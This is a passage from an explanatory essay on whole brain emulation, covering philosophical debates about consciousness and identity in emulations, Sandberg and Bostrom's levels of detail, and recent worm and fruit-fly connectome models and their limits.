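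The exception for 6c makes sense if being the same person depends on history as well as physical make-up, just as a forged banknote is still a forgery even if it matches a genuine one atom for atom.

### Water pipes and second copies

An objection to 6b comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle considered a program that reproduces the pattern of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese reproducing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one valve for each synapse. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. On his view, the program copies the form of the brain's activity but not its power to cause mental states. His example concerns understanding, but the same reasoning challenges the claim that an emulation would have experiences.

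David Chalmers replied with a thought experiment in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the chips could not support experience, the person's experience would have to vanish suddenly at some point, or fade while they went on sincerely describing bright colours and sharp pains. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible and concluded that the experience would probably remain.

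Searle argued, as Sandberg and Bostrom noted, that replacement would gradually remove conscious experience, the kind of outcome Chalmers found implausible. They therefore disagree about whether someone who reasons normally could be so wrong about their own experience. An emulation's behaviour cannot settle this, because both sides predict the same behaviour. This weakens the roadmap's suggestion that apparent success with WBE would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. An emulation's reports of pain would still be better evidence than a chatbot's, since the same steps would produce them as in a human.

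The hardest problem for 6c is that an operator can run one scan on two computers. The two emulations are different people, since one can stop while the other continues, so they cannot both be the same person as the original. There is no reason to pick one over the other, so it seems that neither is. But then whether an emulation is the original person depends on whether somebody elsewhere has started another, which is hard to believe.

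In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replied to puzzles of this kind by arguing that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity, and that a person can have this continuity with two successors. The wording of 6c is compatible with his view, because an emulation can qualify as a "surviving continuer" without being the same person. Critics can still doubt that continuity justifies self-concern. If a scan left the original person alive, that person might find little comfort, when dying, in knowing that a copy would carry on.

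Replacing the brain gradually avoids creating a second copy, but it doesn't prove that the person survives. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed to another of Parfit's thought experiments, in which a series of tiny physical changes leads from one person to a clearly different one.

### Later standards

Muehlhauser defined WBE as criterion 6a so that he could ask Koene how much detail an emulation would need without getting into these disputes about consciousness or identity. Koene replied that the 2008 report was a poor basis for the question because it dealt almost entirely with acquiring structural data and did not address how to work out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. He thought nobody could do that without first deciding what counts as a satisfactory emulation.

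Bostrom also moved towards a standard based on work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that the aim is to capture enough of the brain's functional properties for the emulation to "perform intellectual work", and not to predict exactly what the original brain would have done. He then distinguished three kinds of result:

- A high-fidelity emulation has all the knowledge, skills, capacities and values of the original. This is stricter than criterion 5, which requires only most memories and skills.
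- A distorted emulation can do mostly the same intellectual work, but some of its dispositions are significantly non-human. It could meet 6a and fail criterion 4.
- A generic emulation is somewhat like an infant. It lacks the adult's skills and memories but can learn most of what a normal human can, which nearly satisfies criterion 4.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom thought cruder methods would probably produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before anyone achieved a high-fidelity emulation. If he is right, an emulation could meet 6a before any emulation met criterion 4 or 5, and Muehlhauser's definition would count it as a success.

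A standard based only on work would also admit systems that are not emulations. Schons, the project lead for the 2025 report on brain emulation, told the Allen Institute that large language models are brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. A personalised Turing test would show only whether the judges found a difference, so the language model trained on a diary might pass if the questions stayed close to what the diarist wrote about or the judges believed the details it made up.

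Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that even a recording of everything a person senses and does would be enough to build an emulation. They put a lifetime's recording at less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, spread over 10²² possible connections between pairs of neurons. If the wiring followed no pattern, just listing which connections exist would take about

10¹⁴ × log₂(e × 10²² / 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits

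or 14 times the whole recording. Real wiring has patterns, so the true figure is lower, but this leaves out the strength of each synapse. A million-word diary holds only about 5 × 10⁷ bits.

The 2025 report deals with this by setting requirements for how a model is built. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by five conditions:

- It covers approximately all the neurons.
- An accurate connectome at the level of synapses constrains it.
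- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, which have no internal shape but still receive and send signals.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes.

The diary model fails from the start. But the list does not include changes in synapses or neuromodulation, so a model could qualify without being able to learn, and would then fail criterion 4. The Roadmap also defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of neurons across 95% of the volume. The human brainstem, which helps control sleep and waking, makes up less than 5% of the brain's neurons and less than 5% of its volume, so a model could omit it and still count as whole.

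A model can meet the minimum without being accurate. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by how well a model's predictions match a biological reference, and leaves out consciousness and the preservation of personality. It also scores existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none does well on all of them. A summary posted at its release, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, calls for testing predicted neural activity, behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances. To test responses to disturbances, researchers could silence the same neurons in a fly and in its model, then compare what each does. A model that had matched the fly's normal behaviour through the wrong mechanism would probably fail.

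## How much detail is enough, and what has been learned since 2008?

Sandberg and Bostrom connected the eleven levels to the nine criteria by assuming that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, a complete parts list and scan (criteria 1a and 1b) would be enough to meet the higher criteria. This assumption holds if brains have scale separation, meaning that a modeller can predict their large-scale behaviour without modelling the smallest parts individually.

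### Lasers, computers and turbulence

A physicist can accurately simulate how a laser's patterns of light grow and decay without following any of the huge number of atoms that interact with its electromagnetic field. Similarly, an engineer can simulate a computer's logic without simulating its electric currents. Turbulent fluids have no such separation between scales, so predicting the large-scale flow means simulating everything down to the smallest scale.

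Sandberg and Bostrom considered four places where a brain might have a cut-off:

- **Synapses.** A simple rule for signals and connection strengths could replace the detailed chemistry. This would suit level 4 or 5.
- **Molecular concentrations.** Average concentrations could replace individual molecules, as they do at levels 6 and 7.
- **Minicolumns.** The activity of narrow columns of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, might matter rather than the activity of each neuron. This would suit level 3, but they thought it less likely.
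- **Atoms.** A model could treat the brain as a system of interacting atoms. They thought this cut-off likely to exist but very demanding to compute.

Small disturbances can have large effects in a brain. For example, stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision in a sensory task. This is evidence against a cut-off at minicolumns, but not at synapses, because a level 4 model includes every neuron and could reproduce the effect.

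Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that WBE is infeasible if no cut-off exists, but they worded their assumption that one exists in two ways. In one passage, the right level enables "the higher criteria" to be met, and in another it is enough for "one or more" of the criteria. A model that only sleeps and wakes (criterion 3) would satisfy the weaker wording. Different criteria may also have different cut-offs. Level 4 might be enough for a model that behaves like a mouse, while a particular mouse's memories require level 6.

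Sandberg and Bostrom proposed finding the cut-off by emulating small parts of the nervous system at several levels of detail and comparing each emulation with the real tissue. If an emulation reproduces the tissue's function, its level is detailed enough for that part. A failure is harder to interpret, because the level may be too coarse or the modellers may have set the parameters wrongly.

### An informal poll

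The 2007 workshop's consensus of levels 4 to 6 came from an informal poll. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9, although mature ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5.

The poll is very weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thanked only 13 participants by name, including three philosophers and an economist, and did not publish the exact question or the votes for each level. The consensus also covers a wide range, from level 4 to level 6, and the roadmap estimates that level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4.

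The poll nevertheless shaped a later forecast. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 scenarios and drew the required emulation level at random in each. He centred the draws on detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level, based on the workshop consensus. In half of the scenarios where WBE arrived at all, it arrived before 2064. He warned that the model largely combined his own guesses.

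### Reasons to go deeper, and reasons to stop

Level 3 records average firing rates and loses the timing of spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that people recognise images faster than a neuron can convey a reliable rate. A neuron that fires 20 times a second produces only one spike in 50 milliseconds. But a level 3 population contains about 1,000 neurons, which together produce about 1,000 spikes in that time, so their average rate could still change quickly. Learning is a better reason to model individual spikes, since it can depend on their order. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that the evidence that spike timing matters was incomplete.

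Fiala thought capturing what is specific to one brain would take at least level 4. If two brains differ only in the connections within each group of 1,000 neurons, their level 3 models could be identical. Other participants thought individuality would require level 5.

Dendrites are a strong reason to choose level 5. Signals that arrive on the same branch can interact instead of simply adding up, so parts of one neuron can behave like a small network. Ion channels also vary widely, and their mix affects how a neuron fires. On the other hand, Izhikevich's much simpler model reproduces 21 features of neural firing using 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin–Huxley equations reproduce 19 using 1,200. That comparison covers only the cell body, so it can't show whether a model may ignore the dendrites.

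Fiala suspected an emulation would need level 6 or deeper to capture second messengers, which relay signals inside cells, and how neurons adapt by changing their proteins. Neuromodulators can also switch a network from one firing pattern to another. But Sandberg and Bostrom thought a few variables per synapse would probably reproduce most observed forms of learning.

Concentrations describe very small spaces poorly. A synaptic spine may contain so few molecules of one type that chance affects whether a reaction happens. Modelling the statistics of this noise might be enough, in which case levels 8 to 10 would be unnecessary.

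The case against level 11 rests on decoherence, the loss of quantum superpositions through contact with the surroundings. Estimates of how long this takes for ions and microtubules (protein tubes inside cells) range from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, and even the longest is ten billion times shorter than a millisecond. Supporters of quantum theories of consciousness reply that the brain may protect superpositions for longer, but Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that such effects matter for intelligence or consciousness.

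### Thirteen complications

Sandberg and Bostrom also informally estimated whether an emulation would need each of 13 features that ordinary brain models often omit, and how much trouble each would cause.

| Likelihood of being needed | Feature | Difficulty if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Short-term adaptation of synapses; undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators; undiscovered ion channels | Minor |
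| Likely | Spinal cord | Minor |
| Somewhat likely | Signals that diffuse between cells; the body's chemistry; new neurons and remodelled connections | Medium |
| Possible | Glia, the cells that support neurons | Minor |
| Possible | Direct electrical effects between neighbouring neurons | Medium |
| Very unlikely | The brain's activity at the moment of scanning; quantum computation; analog computation | Profound |
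| Very unlikely | True randomness | Medium to profound |

The "minor" rating for undiscovered neuromodulators looks too optimistic. Adding another chemical to a model is easy, but Sandberg and Bostrom described measuring and modelling all the modulatory interactions as "a sizeable challenge". Glia could increase storage requirements at least tenfold if they process information in fine detail. They would increase processing requirements less, because their calcium signals take seconds or longer.

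The low rating for momentary activity has better support. Some people have recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity had temporarily stopped. An emulation that started without the original activity would probably lose only the most recent memories.

### Working out what each part does

Koene objected that the roadmap neglected what engineers call system identification, which means inferring a component's function from its inputs and outputs. This objection applies at every level of emulation. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he suggested treating a piece of the brain as a black box, deciding which signals matter, and finding the function that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. His example was Ted Berger's work on a prosthetic hippocampus, a replacement for part of a brain region involved in memory, which suggested that modelling spike patterns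 may often be enough.

Koene expected an emulation to mix levels. His "hunch" was that researchers would collect most data at one level and finer data where local details mattered. He thought they would probably study proteins closely in sample tissue to learn how to set a model's parameters, without having to map every protein in a brain. He answered "Yes-ish" when asked whether he accepted scale separation.

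Sandberg and Bostrom recognised this problem in the roadmap. They called estimating a model's parameters from images the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan, and they made deducing function from scans a milestone. They also listed some clues that help to identify types of synapse and neuron. Under an electron microscope, synapses with a thick dark layer on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, while those with a thin layer appear to inhibit it. Gene activity can indicate which ion channels a neuron uses. These clues leave much of each synapse's strength unknown, and Koene is right that the roadmap has no worked-out method for estimating it.

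Recording activity does not fully solve the problem either. Different combinations of ion channels can produce the same activity, so a model may match a recording even if its ion channels are wrong. Large brains are also very hard to record. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single cells.

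### Wiring and activity in a worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers mapped its wiring in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well this wiring predicts activity. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals did not spread as models based on anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

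This is direct evidence that a wiring map can omit something important, and it makes leaving out neuromodulators and diffusing signals harder to justify. The worm is a less useful test of level 4 because most of its neurons do not spike. Koene also thought it was an odd model for larger brains because its neurons are so specialised that each is more like a human brain region.

### A fly brain made of identical neurons

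Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried a very simple model on a much larger brain. They took the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain and gave all 127,400 neurons the same electrical properties. For each neuron, the voltage v and the accumulated input g follow two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

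The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts, and a neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. The constants T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade, respectively. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. An inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount. At these settings, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input from about 160 excitatory synapses to fire. The 0.275 millivolts per synapse was the model's only free parameter. The other values came from earlier work, the wiring map, and software that predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter.

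The team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts would fire. It fired in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then compared the model with living flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that 11 types would make the mouthparts extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also made the mouthparts extend. The model was right about 101 types, or 95%. Always predicting no effect would have been right for 87%, so the ten correct positive predictions are more impressive than the overall accuracy. Across all 164 tested predictions, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding these 106, the figure was 84%.

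The model also predicted that one poorly understood class of taste neurons would suppress feeding. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but experiments confirmed the prediction.

The model's errors also suggest what detail it lacks. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting a neuron often has no effect. This may explain why the model missed one inhibitory cell type that seems to trigger feeding by switching off another inhibitory neuron. The model also failed to predict the role of a cell type called Usnea, which apparently relies on neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues could probably fix the first problem within level 4 by adding background activity, but to fix the second they would need to model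 more of the brain's chemistry.

### From eyes to legs

The map that Shiu and colleagues used did not include the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and body. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a map of the brain and nerve cord, joined through an intact neck. It covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took 44 person-years of labour. About 12% of neurons in the male brain are wired differently from those in the female brain, which is a problem for level 2's idea of a connectome shared by the whole species.

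Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, had already connected the earlier brain model to a virtual body with 87 joints. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the parts interact. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the brain model, which activate neurons involved in grooming. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of its brain. The program reads the activity of a small number of these in the model and passes it to software trained to imitate fly movements. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds.

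The virtual fly walks to food, stops to groom itself and then eats. But the team chose the links between brain activity and movement partly by hand, and the visual input has so little influence on behaviour that they called it "decorative". They wrote that the work does not prove structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon announced it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Philip Shiu, the company's head of engineering, acknowledged that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

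Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic movement can be very misleading. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained a separate artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argued that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the connectome, because all the learning took place in the added network. The shuffling test supports Shiu's original model much better than Eon's video does, because it shows that the result disappears without the right wiring.

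Mineault criticized "uploaded fly" claims made by hobby projects that used the newer male map, but some of his criticism also applies to Eon's fly. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. He also noted that wiring is very similar from one fly to another and determines much of what a fly brain does, whereas learning has a larger role in the mammalian cortex. A method that works for flies may therefore work less well for mice or people.

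### Where the flies stand on the two scales

Shiu's model is at the simple end of level 4. It has individual neurons and spikes but lacks the varied firing properties and changing synapses that level 4 also includes. On the second scale, it falls between criteria 2 and 3. It runs an incomplete brain database, but it has no background activity, so it cannot show the sleep or waking states that criterion 3 gives as examples.

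Eon's fly uses the same brain model, so that part is also at level 4. The software that moves its body is closer to level 1, since it performs a function without representing the neurons responsible. The complete system shows more behaviour than Shiu's model, but it doesn't meet criterion 3 because the brain model has no activity of its own. It also can't learn, which rules out criterion 4.

The male connectome has no emulation level because it is a map rather than a running model. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* reports that the map comes from a single fly, so it supplies much of the structure needed for criterion 1b and for one individual's brain database, but it contains too little information about function to complete either.

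### Finding one animal's memories

Criterion 5 depends on what stores memories and whether a scan can detect it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought learning might change which neurons are connected, as well as how strongly. Most synaptic spines in an adult brain last for months, although some change within hours or days. Strengthening a synapse probably changes its size and shape, so a detailed scan might recover part of a memory, but it would miss changes that leave no visible trace, such as those that activate a silent synapse.

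Nobody has yet trained a fly, scanned its brain and shown that the emulation remembers the training. In Shiu's fly model, every synapse has the same strength, so a memory survives only if learning changed the number of synapses or which neurons they connect.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, concludes that it is still "a central, unresolved question" which biological details a faithful emulation needs. It recommends gathering wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then testing which details a model can leave out. Such combined datasets are still exceptionally rare.
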